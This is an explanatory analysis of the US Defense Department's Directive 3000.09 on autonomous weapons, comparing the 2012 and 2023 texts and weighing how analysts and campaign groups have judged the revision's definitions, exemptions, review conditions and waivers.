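# The 2023 Revision of the Pentagon's Directive on Autonomous Weapons, in Retrospect

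## The 2012 directive and its senior review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's internal policy on weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. It applies to every part of the department and covers weapons from design to use in combat. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012. The department reissued it in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a further update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

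Much of the directive concerns ordinary weapons management, such as testing, training and legal checks. Its distinctive part is the senior review, an extra approval that three top defence officials must give before a weapon enters formal development and again before it is fielded. Whether a weapon needs that approval depends on how much of the targeting it does by itself and on its intended use.

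### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a human operator. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an example in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours. When it detects emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks, without anyone having chosen that particular radar.

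A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has identified. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon can also track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided a person still decides which targets to engage.

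An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text) selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The usual example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships since 1980. According to Michael Horowitz's 2025 War on the Rocks article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a sailor normally controls the gun directly, but if more missiles or aircraft come in than one person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could.

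All these definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. Allen points out that machine learning appears nowhere in them. The decades-old Harpy counts as autonomous, while a hypersonic missile that used the latest AI only to improve its flight path would not.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less sharp than the examples suggest. Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch, when nobody can check what the seeker has found. The 2012 text still classes them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. The same missile could therefore be classed either way, depending on how its crews plan to use it. The 2012 text also left "specific target group" undefined. If every tank of a given model counted as a group, a missile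 sent to hunt for that model would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) closed the gap by specifying that a particular formation of tanks is a group but a type of tank is not.

### Which weapons were exempt in 2012

The 2012 directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser.

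Among the weapons it does cover, the 2012 text let three groups skip the senior review and go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. If the weapon sat on an uncrewed platform, its design had to ensure that a lost communications link would not lead it to choose new targets for itself.
- Supervised autonomous weapons for local defence of crewed installations and crewed platforms, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons could not select humans as targets.
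- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people).

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions needed the senior review. The Phalanx was exempt because it defends the crewed ship that carries it. The same gun on a ship with no crew would have needed approval, and so would an American Harpy, since it goes out to destroy radars and defends nothing nearby. A sentry gun at the gate of a base that chose human targets by itself was not forbidden, but it would also have needed approval because the exemption did not cover weapons that chose people as targets.

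Exempt weapons still had to meet the directive's general standards. The 2012 text required realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covered, new tests after changes to the system, and controls that trained operators could readily understand. Above all, each weapon had to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

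The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Service reads the standard as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. In 2013 the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked whether a single operator overseeing a dozen supervised weapons would satisfy the standard, a question the text does not settle.

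### The two approvals

A military service or defence agency that wanted a non-exempt weapon needed approval at two stages from three officials: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. The first approval came before formal development and the second before fielding, which means putting the weapon into operational use rather than tests, exercises or experiments. The 2012 text does not define formal development. The Department of Defense later fixed its start for large programmes at "Milestone B", a decision point in the acquisition process, and for smaller ones after the preliminary design review.

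The Department of Defense set five conditions for the first approval and six for the second. They line up as follows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed such judgment, and use with due care and within the law of war |
| Timing | The weapon completes an engagement in the time its commander intends, or else breaks off or seeks an operator's input | – |
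| Failures | The design minimises the probability or consequences of failures that could cause unintended engagements or loss of control | Sufficient safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms and information security are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | – | Operators and commanders have, and use, training and doctrine that explain the limits of the weapon's autonomy |
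| Controls | – | Trained operators can understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The senior review covered four subjects twice, first as a design or plan and later as something the programme had to demonstrate. Reviewers could therefore stop a weapon before the department had spent heavily on it, or later if the finished product fell short of the design.

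The 2012 text also allowed the three reviewers to ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirements, except for the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need." The text does not explain what makes a need urgent.

People who know the review process well disagree about how hard it is. In the CSIS article, Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous" and notes that each of its 11 requirements calls for considerable evidence. He adds that, as of 2022, no part of the department had tried to pass it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, calls the reviews "a simple checklist" of rules that already exist. Horowitz is closer to right about the content of the requirements, because nearly all of them restate what the directive or the law already demands of weapons exempt from the review. The burden Allen describes is also real, but it comes from having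 to prove each point to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

### A ban that the text does not contain

The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon or require a "human in the loop", the common phrase for a person who approves each individual attack. Carter himself noted that the directive does not use the phrase in his essay for the journal Dædalus, *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Carter, 2022). Even so, the department's critics and its own officers have often misread the directive on both points since the beginning.

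Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Their response to the directive, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), welcomed it as "in effect a moratorium". The *Review* treated the exemption for non-lethal force as the basic rule, so that lethal autonomous weapons were forbidden, and the senior review as a "waiver" of that rule. On that reading, the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review was a loophole within a loophole. The *Review* also credited the directive with recognising a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force.

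It is somewhat understandable that people read the 2012 directive as a ban on weapons outside its exemptions. The text lists what exempt weapons "may be used" to do, and a reader who stops there could take the list as complete. The next paragraph, however, requires three officials to approve anything outside the list. This is a conditional route to approval, and the text nowhere describes it as an exception to a prohibition. The only waiver is the Deputy Secretary's. Nothing in the wording requires a human "in the loop".

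Some officers inside the department drew much the same conclusion. Allen's CSIS article quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office and said in February 2021 that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. "He is simply wrong," Allen writes. The error is revealing because Pelini worked on counter-drone systems, and supervised defence of a base against incoming drones is close to the centre of what the directive exempts. Allen's other example is weaker. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that lethal force against a person needs a human in the decision, but he presented this as his own line and added that he thought it was well within current policy. The news site Breaking Defense reported it as an official requirement.

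Even Carter, who signed the directive, described it inconsistently. In an undated interview clip, GZERO Media's *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*, he said that under the directive "there will not be weapons that are autonomous" and that a human being would always be involved in the decision. The second claim is a fair paraphrase of "human judgment", but the first contradicts the directive, which defines autonomous weapons, exempts some of them from extra review and sets out how to approve the rest.

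Horowitz argues that talk of a human "in the loop" causes much of the confusion, because people use it for two different decisions. A commander who authorises a mission and a pilot who launches a missile have both exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the missile back. Ordinary radar-guided missiles already work this way, and a missile with an AI seeker would differ only in having a smarter seeker. The United States does promise a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, but that commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, not the directive.

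The third myth Horowitz names is that the directive restricts research, prototypes and experiments. He is right that the senior review does not apply at that stage, but he goes too far in claiming that nothing in the directive regulates such work, since both the 2012 and the 2023 texts expressly cover the design, development and testing of weapons. He thinks these myths slow the military's adoption of autonomy because officials avoid projects they wrongly believe to be forbidden or hopelessly bureaucratic. He names no programme that stalled for this reason, though Pelini's remark shows how one could.

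### Why the department reissued it

The original directive required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. If the department did none of these, the directive would expire on 21 November 2022. Human Rights Watch counted this among the policy's weaknesses. The amended edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), dated 8 May 2017, dropped the clause and gives only the date on which the directive took effect. The department described the 2017 changes as administrative updates to titles and references and did not mention the deletion. The directive therefore stayed in force after 21 November 2022, and the original deadline did not force its reissue in January 2023.

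In FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022), Horowitz explained that all Pentagon directives need to be reviewed every ten years. The Department of Defense's January 2023 press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, likewise cites requirements to update directives within certain periods, along with changes in the department and in the world.

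*NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, notes that the Pentagon split the acquisition under secretary's office in two in 2018. From then on, one of the three signatures required for the review belonged to a post that no longer existed. The 2017 amendment did not fix this because it came a year before the split.

Technology had also changed. The boom in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, began in the year Carter signed the directive, and the department adopted ethical principles for AI only in 2020. The 2012 text reflected neither, which made it hard to apply to weapons that learn from data. Allen asked whether a weapon would have to go back to the three reviewers every time its developers retrained its software on new data. If so, he warned, an already formidable barrier might become insurmountable. Horowitz cites the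 war in Ukraine as another reason to revise the directive, because electronic jamming there cut the links to remotely piloted aircraft and strengthened the case for weapons that can work without such links. He also thought that misreadings of the directive, inside and outside the Pentagon, were reason enough for a new text.

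## What the January 2023 revision changed

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the new text on 25 January 2023. Horowitz told reporters that day that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). He was right about the policy's overall structure, but several wording changes moved particular kinds of weapon into or out of the senior review.

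### What stayed the same

The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" from "human operator" in the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, but its glossary defines an operator as a person. Both versions require that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and neither defines the phrase. Scharre, who compared the two texts for the Center for a New American Security, thinks changing that phrase would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at United Nations talks around it.

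Weapons outside the exemptions still need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy signs both times, as does the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who replaces the Chairman. The third signature used to come from an acquisition under secretary whose job no longer exists. It now comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before formal development and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

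The directive still leaves out cyber capabilities. Horowitz explained that other policies already govern them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

### Stricter requirements

The 2012 text limited engagements only in time. The 2023 text also limits them by geographic area and by other environmental and operational conditions. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". That is correct, but the text sets no maximum area or duration. The limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend, so a weapon that searched for targets across a very large area for many hours could still comply.

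Before formal development, the reviewers must now also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The fielding review does not include this condition, although by then the programme must have shown that operators can use the weapon within the law of war.

Weapons that contain AI face an extra condition at both approvals. They must be consistent with the department's 2020 ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and with a 2022 plan for implementing them. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz told reporters that these policies already applied to every departmental system that uses AI, so the new condition adds only a check by the three reviewers. Together with the condition on non-targets, it brings the first approval from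 five conditions to seven, while the second goes from six to seven.

Some of the older conditions also became more demanding. In 2012 a design had to minimise the probability or consequences of failures, and it must now minimise both. Before a weapon is fielded, its programme must now have a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Scharre links the added monitoring to the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail when conditions differ from those it was built for.

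The rule on modified weapons is probably the most consequential of the stricter rules. An approved autonomous weapon must go through both approvals again if changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the reviewers approved. This largely answers Allen's question about whether every round of retraining would send a weapon back to the reviewers. Retraining alone does so only if the resulting algorithm "substantially" differs from the approved one. The text does not define "substantially", which gives programmes a reason to seek a broad approval the first time.

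The senior review now also explicitly covers older weapons that gain autonomy through a modification. Lauren Kahn (2023) notes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that this applies even if the weapon has been in service for years.

Finally, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons no longer covers a weapon that also has an autonomous mode. This matters mainly for offensive weapons that an operator could switch between modes, because the other exemptions still apply. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, for example, are air and missile defence systems that can work at several levels of autonomy. When either switches to automatic fire against a salvo of missiles, the exemption for supervised defence covers it. Scharre, who mentions both systems, therefore goes too far in taking the new wording to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs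 review.

Even for those weapons, it is not entirely clear what counts as a mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses Altius drones, made by the defence company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but the exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function. An Altius that always waits for an operator's decision would therefore seem to be exempt from the review. Commanders would need approval to let it choose its own targets later, unless that use fell within another exemption.

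### Looser requirements

The two largest relaxations concern defensive weapons. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons from the senior review when they were used for the "static defense of manned installations" or the "onboard defense of manned platforms". Scharre reads this as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text extends the exemption to networked defence, so a missile battery located elsewhere can protect a base without the review.

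According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), such a weapon may go on firing even if the network fails and nobody is on site to supervise the weapon. The 2023 text does not clearly allow this. The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, which must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement even during a system failure, and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A weapon that kept firing when nobody could stop it would fit the definition of "operator-supervised" poorly. However, the text has no explicit rule for a lost network, so a programme could argue that its weapon still qualifies.

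The second relaxation is a new exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It is broader than the exemption for crewed ships and bases, which applies only to local defence against attacks that are time-critical or threaten to overwhelm the defenders. The new exemption has neither limit and requires only that the vehicles or vessels be "operationally deployed".

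Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, provided it did not target people. His example leaves out the requirement that an operator be able to call it off, but he is right that the text does not separate defence from attack for a vehicle in enemy territory. The limit to materiel targets also protects people less than it may seem to, since most tanks have crews.

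Another change affects every weapon the directive covers. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, and the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees, noting that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. The practical effect is probably small, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform in war. The department also didn't apply the change consistently, since the 2023 section on testing still begins with the aim of "ensuring" that weapons function as anticipated.

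A new glossary sentence may matter more. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Reviewers can therefore accept some risk of mistaken attacks in exchange for a useful weapon.

Human Rights Watch raised three further objections to the wording, which look weaker beside the full texts:

- **"Control".** The department removed several references to losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how "control" differed from "judgment". Elsewhere, though, the 2023 text refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which would cover an enemy who disrupts a weapon without taking it over.
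- **"Unintended engagement".** This used to mean force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and now means force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the change would exclude harm to bystanders. However, both definitions go on to include unacceptable collateral damage, a phrase that Human Rights Watch left out of its quotations.
- **"Shall" and "will".** The 2023 text replaces "shall" with "will", which Human Rights Watch thought less binding. The department's style guide tells drafters not to use "shall".

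The waiver became easier to request. The 2012 text joined the three reviewers with "and", while the 2023 text uses "or", so, as Scharre points out, any one of the officials can now ask for a waiver without the others' agreement. The Deputy Secretary still decides whether to grant it. The grounds changed slightly, from "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need", and neither text defines the term. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, and give the waiver's reason and expected duration (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

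### Two deleted safeguards

Two safeguards from 2012 are missing from the 2023 text. Scharre, who annotated only the changes he thought most significant, mentions neither.

The first was the rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets if they lose communications. Without this rule, a designer might seem free to build an armed drone that starts choosing its own targets when an enemy jams its communications.

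Other clauses cover most of the gap. A drone built to do that would have an autonomous mode, so it would lose the semi-autonomous exemption and need the senior review unless another exemption applied. If the drone did it by accident, the general duty to minimise failures would apply, since the glossary lists communications degradation as a cause of failure. The 2012 rule was also not absolute, because a weapon that broke it could still go to the three reviewers for approval. Engineers have mainly lost a plain instruction, and must now work out the same result from several clauses.

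Under the second safeguard, the waiver did not cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception and allows a waiver of all the requirements in the section on the review, including its two legal conditions.

Even with a waiver, the military must still conduct a legal review before fielding a weapon. A separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires the military services and defence agencies to conduct legal reviews whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. That paragraph rests on other departmental directives that remain in force. A waiver can now remove the senior officials' own check that the legal review is complete. It can also remove the directive's explicit requirement for a preliminary legal review before formal development, because the separate paragraph does not specify the stage at which a review must take place.

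### A clearer procedure

A programme manager could learn from the 2012 text that a weapon needed approval, but not how to get it. "It wasn't necessarily clear what to do, who do I talk to," Scharre told Breaking Defense. The 2023 text directs requests to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Horowitz held that post at the time.

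The department also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair, and its members come from the following offices:

- the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews
- the General Counsel, the department's chief lawyer
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
- the Joint Staff, which sends representatives for strategy, communications and force structure, and the Chairman's legal counsel

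The working group gathers the information the reviewers need, or, as Horowitz put it to DefenseScoop, it will "put the paper package together". It also advises programmes on whether a weapon needs the senior review and what problems might come up, but only when a military service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency asks. The group makes no decisions itself, and the text gives it no power to call in a weapon that nobody has brought forward.

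A new paperwork rule partly makes up for this. Scharre says the ordinary acquisition process previously had no "box to check" prompting officials to ask whether a weapon needed the review. The 2023 text requires the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to create one. Programmes will have to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and should do so before formal development and again before fielding. The text does not require them to publish the decision or send it to the working group.

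The department also defined fielding for the first time. The definition covers any weapon in operational use, including a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon an experiment while using it in combat.

Finally, the 2023 text includes a flowchart for programmes that propose to develop, field or modify a weapon. It asks four questions in order:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?
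2. Is it a supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, and targets only materiel?
3. Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and targets only materiel?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

If the answer to any question is yes, the programme continues through ordinary acquisition. If all four answers are no, the weapon goes to the three reviewers, who must approve it before the programme may develop or field it. The chart does not show the waiver.

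### Four weapons under both texts

The table applies the two texts to four hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised anti-missile gun on a crewed ship | Exempt, as onboard defence of a crewed platform | Exempt for the same reason, but the programme should document the exemption |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed vessel | Needs senior review, because the exemption covers only crewed platforms and installations | Exempt, if the vessel is operationally deployed and an operator can stop the gun |
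| A loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on a target) that searches an area for any tank of one model | Unclear: exempt if all tanks of that model form a "specific target group", otherwise needs senior review | Needs senior review, because a model of tank is not a specific target group |
| A fielded semi-autonomous missile that gains an autonomous attack mode through a software update | Needs senior review, because the new use falls outside the exemptions, but no clause deals with updates by name | Needs senior review, under an explicit rule for modified weapons |

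The gun on the uncrewed vessel is the only one of the four that clearly needed the senior review under the 2012 directive and no longer does.

The revision changed the missile's treatment less than it may appear. The 2012 text already required commanders to get approval before modifying weapons for uses outside the exemptions. The 2023 text makes this rule easier for programme managers to find, but the timing of the first approval remains awkward because, outside the largest programmes, it depends on a preliminary design review, which a software update may never have.

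The result for the loitering munition depends on the new definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considers the most significant clarification in the directive.

Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or choosing targets themselves. The 2023 definition does not specify how long targets still count as a group after they separate.

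## How analysts have judged the revision

Analysts mostly agree that the 2023 revision kept the 2012 policy and clarified its procedure, but they disagree about whether that was enough. Horowitz and Kahn think the policy was sound and mainly needed explaining. Human rights and arms control groups think it restrains the military too little. Some analysts writing in 2026 object instead that the directive sorts individual weapons into categories while software increasingly determines what those weapons attack.

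### A sound policy that needed explaining

In her Lawfare article, Kahn argues that the main fault of the 2012 text was its unclear scope, not a lack of restrictions. Campaigners outside the Pentagon read it as a moratorium. They also took its expiry date as a sign that the department was only postponing its pursuit of "killer robots", though all departmental directives have such dates. Inside the Pentagon, some leaders saw the senior review as a bureaucratic barrier to any kind of autonomy. If both groups misunderstood what the directive covered, a clearer account of the existing rules could help correct them, but extra restrictions would not have.

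Kahn therefore values the parts of the revision that help officials sort weapons correctly. The new text separates AI from autonomy, which people often confused in the 2012 debate. Its rule on modified weapons suits systems that change through repeated software updates. She also hopes that the flowchart and the working group will make the process easier to understand in a department that worries about its own technical literacy. She thinks an outright ban would be a worse tool, because bans tend not to cover the most common military uses of autonomy and leave loopholes for states that want the weapons anyway.

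Colonel Pelini herself mistakenly believed that policy required a human in every engagement decision, which supports her account of the confusion inside the Pentagon. Her history of the campaigners is less convincing. She thinks the reading of the directive as a moratorium helped create the Stop Killer Robots coalition, but Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition in 2012 and published that reading in 2013.

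The new text did not end the confusion either. Two days after its release, Emmons (2023) reported in Lawfare's *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* that the working group now reviews autonomous weapons and that the approval criteria had not changed. Both statements are wrong. Three senior officials still decide, and the revision added criteria at both stages. The second error may come from Horowitz's remark to Breaking Defense that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". He seems to have been referring to who must approve a weapon.

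Horowitz conceded in 2025 that the update "did not fully address" the myths about bans, humans in the loop and limits on research. This is stronger evidence that the revision fell short than that Kahn's diagnosis was wrong. The phrase "human in the loop" was never in the directive, so redrafting could not remove it. Horowitz now wants the Pentagon to tell its officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a "human in the loop".

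Horowitz's broader defence is that the directive gathers in one place the existing requirements that every weapon work as intended and comply with the law. He argues that a senior review is still useful because it prompts leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows", and because troops will trust a weapon more if it has passed. He also thinks the directive gives other countries a model for their own policies.

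There is some evidence for the last point. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, notes that the United States and several allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, used the new definition of an autonomous weapon in draft articles submitted to United Nations talks in March 2023. This shows agreement among allies who already worked together at the talks, but not that the directive has changed how any of them build or buy weapons.

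### Too little restraint

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the revised directive together in February 2023. They welcomed some of it, including the geographic limits on engagements, but judged it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. They want governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. More than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross also want a treaty that combines prohibitions and regulations.

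The directive contains neither prohibition. Human Rights Watch sees the difference in outlook most clearly in the new glossary sentence on failures, which says that minimising risk does not mean "never engaging targets". It replies that never engaging may be exactly right for a weapon that targets people.

Horowitz does not defend such weapons on their merits. He finds it much easier to imagine proof that software can recognise enemy ships or aircraft than proof that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant. He also notes that a weapon would fail the legal review if the military could not use it lawfully. But if software became good enough at telling combatants from civilians to remove both obstacles, the directive would let the three reviewers approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, while the campaigners' ban would still forbid it.

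Human Rights Watch and the clinic also complain that no policy covers autonomous weapons in other parts of the government, such as the CIA or border control. This is a fair criticism of the United States, but the directive could not have closed that gap because the Pentagon cannot write rules for other agencies. Their objections to particular clauses deserve a more detailed response.

Human Rights Watch objects that officials can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Scharre, who is far friendlier to the revision, also calls this "an escape clause from the approval process entirely". However, a waiver lifts only the senior approvals and the conditions attached to them. The general duties on human judgment, realistic testing and the law of war are in other parts of the 2023 text and still apply. The waiver does remove the check by officials outside the military service that wants the weapon.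 The duty to notify Congress gives lawmakers some oversight, though the notice can come after the waiver.

The clinic's summary makes the clause look worse than it is. It describes ordinary approval of a lethal autonomous weapon as a "waiver" that officials can then waive. Human Rights Watch misread the 2012 text in the same way.

The 2023 text allows international sales of autonomous weapons that pass the existing checks on technology security and foreign disclosure. Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country, and concludes that the directive does nothing to curb proliferation. The Department of Defense used almost the same sentence in 2012, so the revision did not create this problem. The sentence also does not exempt autonomous weapons from any export rule.

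A narrower form of the objection still has merit. The directive adds no condition on how a foreign buyer will use a weapon's autonomy. It requires both senior approvals for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, so a weapon that an American company built only for export might never go to the reviewers.

According to Human Rights Watch, neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. For weapons that need the senior review, the text does assign that decision to the three reviewers, who must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, the military service or agency that develops them decides.

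The United States answers the first point by saying that no single level of human judgment would suit every weapon. In a 2018 paper quoted in the CEBRI article, the US delegation to the United Nations talks argued that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. Horowitz gives examples of how the standard could vary. He imagines a commander exercising judgment by authorising a future uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, which it would then find and attack itself. An autonomous tank would face far more varied surroundings and targets, so he expects it to have closer human oversight and a narrower mission. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, with fewer things the software could mistake for a target.

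Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, finds the campaigners' alternative, "meaningful human control", as ambiguous as the directive's wording. But "control" is a stricter requirement, because Human Rights Watch takes it to include both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The US government rejects the phrase for that reason. Horowitz argues that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided missiles do not have, let alone unguided bombs.

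The CEBRI article raises an objection that Human Rights Watch does not. At the first approval, reviewers now check that a design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The article warns that commanders might later use the weapon in ways nobody envisioned, without adequate judgment. Scharre sees the same words as an improvement, because a weapon's safety and lawfulness depend on how the military uses it. His reading fits the rest of the text better, because the general standard of human judgment is not limited to envisioned planning and use, and the 2023 text requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

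Human Rights Watch notes that the revision replaced "human operator" with "operator", but does not pursue the point because the glossary still requires an operator to be a person. The CEBRI article argues that a "person" in law can be a corporation, which can make decisions through AI, so a human might switch on an AI system that then activates the weapon. It rejects Scharre's assurance that there is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots".

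If the article were right, the consequences would be larger than it suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected. If software could be an operator, a program could choose every target and the weapon would still be exempt from the senior review.

The text does not support that reading. The 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, so the word "human" in front of "operator" was redundant. The article takes its broad meaning of "person" from a wiretapping statute and a law dictionary, which first defines the word as "a human being". Under the directive, the services must train and certify operators, who may or may not be on board the vehicle they operate, and none of this makes sense for a corporation.

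Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association criticizes the revision as a whole. He told Breaking Defense that the extra procedure might look daunting, but he thinks it is meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who now know which steps to follow and which criteria to satisfy. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also told the site that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint".

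Supporters of the revision would accept much of this. Horowitz praises the policy because it "enables" the development of autonomous weapons while ensuring that they work, and Klare's green light would remove the barricade that Kahn describes. Klare and the supporters disagree about whether removing it is good. But Klare's reading omits that a programme manager who once ignored the review because nobody asked about it must now document why the weapon is exempt. Clear rules can speed up the programmes that comply and also expose some that would have escaped review.

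### Categories that no longer fit

Tan accepts the directive's basic categories but thinks they should be defined more precisely. In his example of the drone swarm and the scattered tanks, the swarm counts as semi-autonomous only if the tanks are still the group that the commander selected. Tan worries more that if the swarm's attack then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target should be held responsible.

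The 2023 text gives more guidance here than Tan suggests. Crews using homing weapons must try to ensure that the seeker detects only the selected targets, a condition that would be hard to meet with a swarm searching a wide area for any tank that might have belonged to the formation. The swarm would also have to break off or get operator input if it could not finish within the time and area the commander intended. But a commander could set generous limits, so Tan's request for a clearer definition is reasonable.

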